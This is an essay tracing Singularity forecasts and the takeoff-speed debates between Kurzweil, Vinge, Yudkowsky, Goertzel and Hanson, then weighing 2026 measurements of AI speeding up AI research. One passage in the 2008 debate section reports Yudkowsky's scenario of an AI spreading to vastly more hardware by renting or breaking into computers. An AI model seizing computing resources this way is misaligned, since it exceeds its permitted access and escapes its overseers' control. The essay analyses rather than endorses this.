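Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not be enough, and he thought the "most compelling" approach to the software was to copy the design of the brain. He thought people could slice and scan a frozen brain, and that by 2030 billions of nanobots (robots the size of blood cells) could travel through a living brain's capillaries and record every important detail. The neuroscientist David Linden later objected that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight into it grows only linearly. Kurzweil also mentioned training large neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the connections between neurons) and then letting them read the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s.

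Like Yudkowsky, Kurzweil thought a machine that reached the human level would necessarily pass it, but he put more emphasis on machines' ability to copy learned skills directly, which people can't do with a skill such as speaking French. His company had spent years training one computer to recognise speech, after which anyone could download the result in seconds.

Kurzweil expected people to surpass human intelligence too, by merging with their machines. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he presented amplifying human intelligence as the next stage in humanity's cultural and technological evolution. Nanobots would extend human intelligence from inside the brain, and the non-biological part would grow until it did most of the thinking. He therefore expected superintelligence to remain part of human civilisation and, as he argued in the 2005 book, to reflect that civilisation's values, rather than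 to be a separate being whose goals somebody would have to design. This account leaves out the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which machines become superintelligent before anyone has merged with them.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. He made a public bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the bet was on the programme of a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2002, according to *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*. He put the Singularity itself in the mid-2040s, and his 2005 book set the date at 2045, when he expected artificial computing power to be a billion times that of all human brains. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticises him for defining the event more vaguely than earlier writers had.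 They meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while his book describes a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

### The chat of 11 June 2002

KurzweilAI.net published *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), the transcript of a public chat on the Sci-Fi Channel's website. Asked how far away the Singularity was, Kurzweil said that AI would pass human intelligence by 2029, but that this was not the Singularity. It was "merely" the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially. He predicted that technology would appear "to tear the fabric of human understanding" around the mid-2040s.

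Vinge and Kurzweil agreed on a good deal. Vinge repeated Moravec's remark about riding the curve, and Kurzweil likewise expected people who merged with the technology to see no rupture. Both thought everyone else could describe superhuman minds only by analogy. Kurzweil said that by definition "we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own", although in his essay the year before he had argued that people could make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

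Kurzweil predicted that superintelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed unenhanced, and would use only a tiny part of their ability to meet all of those people's needs. Vinge thought this was one of the more plausible outcomes, and a relatively happy one. Dozois asked why such superior minds should bother to serve anyone. Vinge quoted an answer he had heard from Yudkowsky, "They were designed originally to like us." Kurzweil said they would want to preserve what came before them, as people value things from their own past. His answer doesn't depend on what the designers do, but Dozois pointed out that many people care nothing for the past.

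Vinge and Kurzweil differed most in how sure they were. Vinge was generally optimistic but thought very bad outcomes were possible, and he was not convinced that any particular scenario was the most likely. He also thought the second and third generations of superhuman minds might follow within weeks. Kurzweil said his trends had continued smoothly through wars and depressions, and that only a total disaster could stop them. When he remarked that people are further from ants than from the machines they will build, Vinge added, "The early machines anyway." Kurzweil called that a good point but then said that people would evolve into the machines.

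Yudkowsky was in the audience and sent in two questions. He first asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 when the Singularity would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. Kurzweil answered that a machine passing the Turing test would not immediately have that effect. It would also take time to produce many more such machines, develop them into "true super intelligences", and bring nanotechnology to maturity. This answer removes the contradiction, because the machine of 2029 would be roughly human in ability, but it does not explain why the rest should take about fifteen years if the machines themselves were doing the work.

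In his second question, the last from the audience, Yudkowsky asked what Kurzweil and Vinge would most want to say to the first team to enhance a human or build a self-improving AI, if that team were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted there would be a clear threshold, since enhanced humans already existed, and so did AIs that improved themselves within narrow limits. His advice was "Respect your elders". Vinge said it was very hard to think of surefire safety advice, but he would bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

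### "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity"

Four days later, Yudkowsky (2002) argued on SL4, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, that Kurzweil did not understand the Singularity at all. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil there for working to help people understand it. Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did this partly to nudge the Singularity in a better direction, less polluted by "fear and uncomprehension".

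Yudkowsky first objected that the superhuman minds in Kurzweil's account changed nothing. He cited the answer about 2029, though the line about 2040 that he attributed to Kurzweil came from his own question. He also recalled asking, in a session at a recent Foresight gathering, why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law "to remain on course". Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was the ordinary progress of technology, which produces superhuman minds and then continues at exactly the same pace.

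In the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data, computing power per dollar doubles about every fourteen months in 2000, every ten months in 2029 and every eight months in 2045. Between 2029, when he expects machines to reach the human level, and 2045, the doubling time falls by only about two months. The formula has no term for machines taking over the research, and its data come from a century in which people, whose brains ran at a constant speed, designed every computer.

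Yudkowsky's other main criticism was that Kurzweil left no role for individual action. If a person's work could hasten the Singularity or make it safer, then it might come later or go wrong without that work, and Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil would see this as weakening his case that it was inevitable. He thought Kurzweil insisted for the same reason that AI would come from modelling the brain, which was easier to defend on television, and never admitted that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner. Yudkowsky granted that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, because some of his readers would go on to find the Singularity Institute, but he considered this an accident. He said Kurzweil had an idea but was not "a man with a cause", and that he would reconsider if Kurzweil urged college students to enter the relevant professions or paid for research himself.

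Goertzel's defence only weakly answers these charges, since a person can explain an event very well without believing that anyone can influence it. But Goertzel also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how the Singularity would happen. In October 2000 Yudkowsky had described him as expecting a superhuman AI whose intelligence would rise slowly, within a human economy. Someone with that view would object much less to Kurzweil's smooth curves, and would have more reason to care whether the public was afraid.

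Kurzweil could have answered the first charge from his own essay, which imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would invent ways to become still more intelligent. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. "This, then, is the Singularity," he wrote. This is recursive self-improvement, and it changes the pace of technology. He could also have said that his law already includes feedback from better tools. Each paradigm gets harder to improve as it nears its limits, so progress needs ever more capable researchers to keep growing at the same rate, and the first superhuman researchers might only maintain that rate.

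The two halves of this reply give different dates. A century of progress in an hour is nearly 900,000 times the rate of 2000. If the rate doubles every ten years, as the figure of 20,000 years requires, it will be only about 23 times the rate of 2000 in 2045, and will not reach 900,000 times until almost 2200. Kurzweil did write that the acceleration was itself increasing, which would bring the date forward, but he gave no figure that would bring it forward by 150 years. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore defeats Kurzweil's timetable but not his *concept* of the Singularity. To reach that rate by 2045, the thousand scientists would have to progress faster than the curve, which then couldn't be used to predict when they would do so.

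Kurzweil has a better answer about what individuals can do. When a programmer in the chat asked how to help, he said the Singularity would come from "many thousands of smaller advances", and named molecular computing, brain research, software and communications, any of which a programmer could work on. He also wrote in 2001 that every point on his curves represented "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". In this account, people produce the trend as a group, but no individual is indispensable. That may well be true of faster chips, but it is much less comforting if the first superintelligence keeps whatever goals its makers happened to give it. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil gives people more to do, recommending defences against dangerous technologies and even limited moratoriums on some of them.

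The complaint about brain modelling was unfair, because Kurzweil's essay also describes trained neural networks. Yudkowsky still held the rest of the criticism in 2008, when he commented on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that Kurzweil saw no role for self-improving AI except to maintain "the current curve".

### The forecasts compared with December 2026

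Kurzweil's dates seemed early to most people in 2001, but many people on the lists gave even earlier ones. In April 2001 Goertzel estimated that a team of 15 to 30 people could turn Webmind's software into a "real AI" in one to three years. He called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", on the condition that people really tried. In 2009 he told an audience that seven years remained, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported.

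| Forecaster and year | Event | Date given | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| *Nanotechnology* letter, 1996 | Infinite computing power | About 2025 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Completion of a project to reach the Singularity | 2005 to 2010 (a target) | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Singularity | 2008 | Missed |
| Goertzel, 2001 | "Real AI", given a large enough team | 2002 to 2004 | Missed |
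| Goertzel, 2006 | Singularity, if people really tried | 2016 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | AI at the human level, then beyond it | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2002 and 2005 | Singularity | Mid-2040s, then 2045 | Still open |

Every forecast for a date before 2026 has failed, although Yudkowsky's date was partly a deadline for finishing before nanotechnology arrived, and Goertzel's depended on conditions that were never met. Both men underestimated how much computing power and money the work would need. Yudkowsky made his forecast less accurate when he changed the date from 2025 to 2008.

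Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates have held up better. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 outdo most people at many kinds of intellectual work, including mathematics and programming, and they help with research on their successors. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ended in 2023, but his wider window has four years left, and both it and Kurzweil's 2029 now look quite reasonable. Aaronson, by contrast, guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

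How close Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is to being right depends on what the machine has to do. Chatbots can already pass short versions of the Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the forecast, in which an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include a great deal of physical work. The same source notes that in 2010 Kurzweil rated his past predictions as 86% accurate, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

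Kurzweil was also partly wrong about how AI would develop. Today's leading systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, which is much closer to the approach he ranked second. They are not copies of a brain, and nobody has sent nanobots through a living one. He correctly expected more computing power and spending to matter a great deal, unlike the people who planned to start with two programmers and $100,000. The general theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky hoped for did not produce today's systems either.

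John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected in Edge's *The Reality Club* (2002) to putting any date on human-level AI, since it might take five years or 500. He also faulted Kurzweil for cheering from the sidelines without working on the problem. Goertzel was milder in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx's summary (2007), he credited Kurzweil with rousing public interest but thought him too confident, unlike Vinge. One accurate forecast would not prove McCarthy wrong about the method, because so many people named a date that one of them was likely to come close.

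Kurzweil repeats both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and in September 2026 itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by them. He now speaks of multiplying human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying a billionfold. He has also added a nearer forecast about ageing, though scientists are far from convinced by it. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that he expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, meaning that medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives.

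Others still disagree about the timing by decades. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power and puts it twenty years away, close to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks it is much closer. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December. Altman runs a company that sells AI, and his phrase gives no date, so it is a poor forecast to compare with the others.

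Altman's remarks matter more for the old argument about individual action. He said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. If governments impose such limits, their decisions will partly determine the length of the interval between human-level AI and the Singularity, and Kurzweil's curves don't help predict those decisions.

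## Whether self-improvement would be sudden or gradual

Limits like those Altman mentioned would help only if people had time to impose them, so it matters whether a self-improving machine would overtake others within days or over decades. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list in September 1998, alongside the discussion of Vinge, and again ten years later. Hanson expected intelligent machines to speed up an economy that was already improving itself. Yudkowsky expected one machine to make little progress for a long time and then far surpass everyone else. At the time, nobody could measure how much AI helped to improve AI, but by late 2026 several groups had tried.

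### Hanson's three lessons

Hanson asked where Yudkowsky got his growth estimates, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Hanson thought a hundred thousand years of human improvement was better evidence, and drew three lessons from it:

- People try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of getting better at making improvements.
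- The whole world economy improves together, rather than any one creature improving itself.
- Big, easy improvements are very rare, so growth is mainly an accumulation of small ones.

Yudkowsky replied that a system optimising itself differs in kind from one optimised by something else. He described humans as "A" being optimised by "B", which is evolution, and a seed AI as "C" being optimised by "C". He also denied that past growth had been smooth. In his view, evolution had long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and AI research had produced "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He thought feedback would make this pattern even sharper. He expected programmers to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before a breakthrough set off a very fast rise.

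Hanson's point about easy improvements applies to machines too, since any sensible designer starts with the changes that give the most for the least effort. His point about whole economies is weaker because it comes from a history in which nobody could redesign their own brain. Applying it to a machine that can redesign itself assumes that this ability makes little difference, which is what the debate was about.

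Yudkowsky's distinction is a good reason to distrust Hanson's precedents, but it doesn't establish how fast the growth would be. A savings account with compound interest also fits "C" increasing "C", and at 1% a year its balance takes about seventy years to double. A sudden rise requires the feedback to be strong and quick, which Yudkowsky had to assume.

He had also used the Cro-Magnons as evidence after saying that this was "not a time for analogic reasoning". Hanson noticed the inconsistency and argued that history showed sudden changes in growth *rates*, not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. This history suggested that growth could speed up again, but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

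Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence had sped up culture but had never increased itself. He wrote the difference as an equation, y' = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He meant the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would *not* follow it. His forecast came from his own mental model of a seed AI, which Hanson could not check because nobody had built a seed AI.

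### Big and small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AI progress consists of. Hanson reasoned that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of it, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that the many small insights that take years to learn must matter more. Yudkowsky replied that the main idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. He then summarised five AI advances in a line each, including neural networks and Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO.

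EURISKO was an awkward example because, as Hanson pointed out, Lenat had concluded from it that people had already found most of the big gains. Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a huge collection of commonsense facts entered largely by hand. Yudkowsky wrote that "Lenat's wrong" because Cyc had failed at all its major goals.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and neural networks did turn out to be very successful. But they took decades of smaller improvements and vastly more computing power to become today's leading systems. This history gives some support to both men.

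A third list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. This is a good objection to Hanson, because many small gains can add up to a sudden change if they come quickly enough. Hanson agreed that machines might find such insights faster, all else being equal, but he wanted to know how much faster and whether all else would be equal.

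On 18 September Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's doubling series, in which computers design their own successors. He noted that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also doubted that employing twice as many computer researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky said the series was only an illustration of feedback.

He also thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he could have a machine with transhuman scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity to come between an hour and a year after that, a range that left the speed of the takeoff very uncertain.

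### Vinge's logarithmic law

One reason to expect a slow rise is Vinge's half-joking law, repeated in his 2005 talk, that the effectiveness of software increases only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Suppose effectiveness is the number of zeros in the computer's operations per second. A machine that performs a million operations per second scores 6, and one that performs a trillion scores 12. Doubling the score from 6 to 12 therefore takes a millionfold increase in hardware power, and doubling it again to 24 takes a further trillionfold increase. If hardware power doubled every eighteen months, these increases would take about thirty and sixty years, respectively.

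Under the law, progress is slow when hardware grows at a steady percentage rate. But better software might help people design hardware faster. If hardware's percentage growth rate rose in proportion to software's effectiveness, that effectiveness would grow exponentially, even though the law still held. Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" depended on the opposite happening.

### The debate of 2008

The book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate opens with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that groups of tools do sometimes improve together unusually quickly, but that these "storms" soon run out. He counted at most three in human history that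 had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ideas.

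Yudkowsky attributed the difference to "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it works with. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't give him a better brain. Engelbart's failure therefore shows that tools can improve tools without causing runaway improvement, but it is weaker evidence about machines that do the inventing themselves.

Yudkowsky later argued that a process that feeds on itself should either peter out or explode. He said a soft takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns that was "exactly right", which he compared to flying through a keyhole. One reader objected that the growth constant in the simplest equation for such a process can take any value, so a soft takeoff needs no exact value and no line separates fast growth from slow. The growth equations support this objection, since many different exponents give a gradual rise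 that lasts for decades.

Another reader, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are only a small part of the range of speeds at which a machine might improve. This would be a good argument if the speed were picked at random, but as Phil pointed out, people would do all the early work on the AI and build its parts, so its development would start at a human pace.

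Yudkowsky also argued for a jump without relying on self-improvement. A successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. He accepted that this would do little for a stupid program, but thought it could start a chain reaction in one that was already improving slowly.

### What a nuclear reactor shows about speed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much better at thinking a machine would become by using its thinking to improve itself. He called this the machine's "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Such a reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k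 is above 1.

Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from fission products that took time to decay. Without those neutrons, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

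Yudkowsky used uranium only as an analogy, but delays would matter for an AI too. If a program had to spend weeks or months running experiments and training a successor before it gained anything, its improvements would build up slowly even if the feedback were strong.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. If 1,000 units of effort yield a gain of 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding that gain to the effort raises the next gain only to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short, so one system pulls far ahead.

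He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, though he said Hanson had not confirmed this. Hanson still expected fast change, with the world economy eventually taking between a month and a year to double, but people would have some chance to react along the way.

In favor of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this argument incredibly oversimplified. It is some evidence that progress wouldn't fizzle out below the human level, but it doesn't show how hard the next improvement would be for a designer who started at that level. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong. Economists have since begun to do something similar, using data from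 AI companies.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

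Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method behind the index, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

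METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

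Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In 2008 Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, and Anthropic is evidently trying to prevent such leaks.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double total progress if compute growth stayed the same. If algorithms had supplied half of the growth, they would have to improve three times as fast. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing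 for uncertainty, she used a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If computers and labour matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore estimated the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times Anthropic employees report informally. She compared it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

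If this is right, it counts against the doubling series, which assumes that researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast. Speeding up the researchers tenfold would only double the rate of progress, partly because of Hanson's point about easy improvements.

Another measure, besides METR's, is the loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss shows how badly the model predicts. Kaplan (2026) published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist had done the same for his company. Pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as coding. It would therefore miss any acceleration from that stage.

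Kaplan also reported that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. This fits the earlier belief on the mailing lists that software was the main obstacle. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, whereas Yudkowsky had planned to start with two programmers.

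### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's finding has at least one serious rival explanation. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had already begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-time benefit later. If AI research assistants had caused a second doubling, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

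Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. This makes the timing argument plausible, but it doesn't show what caused Anthropic's later change. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, although outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

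Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but gives it less of the credit. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computers used for research. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A company whose researchers had become much more productive would have good reason to buy more computers, and if that is why Anthropic bought them, AI was still indirectly responsible. Tadepalli's argument doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, since experiments use separate computing power.

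By mid-2026, each of Anthropic's engineers was also adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gave reasons why progress need not have increased by as much. When code takes less effort to write, people test more ideas, including many they would once have thought too unpromising to try. And if a researcher spent half their time coding and AI could not speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double their output.

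### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The strength of the feedback is the modern version of Yudkowsky's k. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. In their model, the strength of the feedback is the product of three quantities:

strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability.

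Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research had both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so each additional point on the Epoch index takes about 15% more efficiency. For the product to reach 1, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

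They concluded that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. By the arithmetic of the falling dominoes, a feedback strength of 0.59 would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times as fast as without feedback, provided staff and computing power kept growing as before. The pace would then level off. A doubling like the one METR measured could therefore come from feedback too weak to sustain itself.

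The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from an older estimate that covers only pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of about sixfold, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. The table below repeats their calculation, changing only this rate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point | Strength if the actual gain is 9% |
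|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.67 |
| 6 times | 9% | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.23 |

The feedback is already close to the threshold under the sixfold estimate and past it under the tenfold one. But research resources may have grown more than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and therefore weaker feedback. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. The data are too poor to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

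In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, adds about 15 points to the index. Capability measured this way rises only with the logarithm of computing power, which is consistent with Vinge's law. But if every point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, logarithmic returns don't prevent runaway self-improvement.

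### What could stop the acceleration

The most likely physical limit on rapid self-improvement is the supply of computers for experiments. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether AI companies can substitute labour for computers. Their basic model suggests that they can, so AI researchers could speed up progress using existing computers. In another version, which allows for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour and computers are almost perfect complements, so a thousand extra researchers would achieve hardly anything without more computers. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which version is right.

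Human labour could also limit the pace of self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better technology makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of human-only tasks. If that share stays fixed, cheaper AI labour eventually stops helping, because research still has to wait for the human tasks. Runaway self-improvement therefore depends on AI learning to do the remaining tasks, not just doing its current ones faster.

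The tasks that remain seem to be the ones that need judgement. In November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon tests, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete would take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks, particularly where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similar, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

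Uneven AI ability could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. This resembles the snaps and bottlenecks that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998, though a snap might double efficiency instead of producing a superintelligence.

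### One change of pace or a continuing acceleration

Forecasts based on the 2026 evidence depend on whether the pace of progress will keep rising. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away and stressed that METR had found no clear bottleneck. But nostalgebraist described Anthropic's progress as roughly a straight line before the change in late 2025 and a steeper straight line after it. If that is correct, the pace rose once and has not yet risen again. One year of noisy data isn't enough to distinguish a single increase in pace from the start of a continuing acceleration.

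Hanson's account fits what has happened so far better than Yudkowsky's. AI now helps to improve AI, but only inside large companies with many researchers and enormous numbers of computers. The change METR measured was in the growth rate, as in Hanson's historical examples, and no system has suddenly jumped far above the rest. However, AI may already be causing most of the acceleration at one leading company, which is much closer to "C" improving "C" than anything in Hanson's history.

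The gradual rise so far also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast of a later jump. In 1998 he wrote that slow improvement would occur only "due to human intervention or added power". AI companies are supplying plenty of both, but his forecast concerned a system that no longer needed either. The clearest test would be to hold a company's staff and computing power constant and see whether its models still improved at an increasing rate. Companies competing to build the best model have little reason to try this, so for now economists have to estimate the answer from whatever data they release.

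## Whether a machine would master its own code before human language

To keep improving without human programmers, an AI would have to become an excellent programmer itself. In June 2002, in an SL4 thread that began as "How hard a Singularity?", Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about whether this would happen before or after the AI learned to talk with people. Both thought the order would affect how quickly an AI went from human ability to something far beyond it.

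### The exchange of June 2002

Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand source code much better than human language at every stage of its growth. An AI can run a program and see what happens, so it gains experience with code far faster than with conversation. Human language also constantly refers to an outside world the AI has never seen, and uses concepts suited to human senses the AI may lack. With code, the AI could use its own concepts and find its own solutions. In his 1998 reply to More, he had predicted that an AI with a built-in sense for code could watch large parts of a program as they ran, so debugging would be "incredibly easy".

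Goertzel thought that rewriting one's own code to become more intelligent was harder than mastering language. He pointed out that nearly everyone can talk, but most people can't program. English sentences rarely have as much logical structure as his example, in which each man owns some dog and each girl has her own favourite nickname for it, but programmers write the equivalent all the time. He granted that a machine would find such logic easier than people do, but he also set a lower standard for its language. It had to communicate acceptably and ask about unfamiliar subjects, but it didn't have to sound human.

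The comparison with people is weak evidence, because human brains evolved to use language, not to program. But Yudkowsky's argument also had a gap. Although an AI can quickly tell whether a program crashes or gives the right answer, it needs much longer to tell whether a change to its own design has made it more intelligent.

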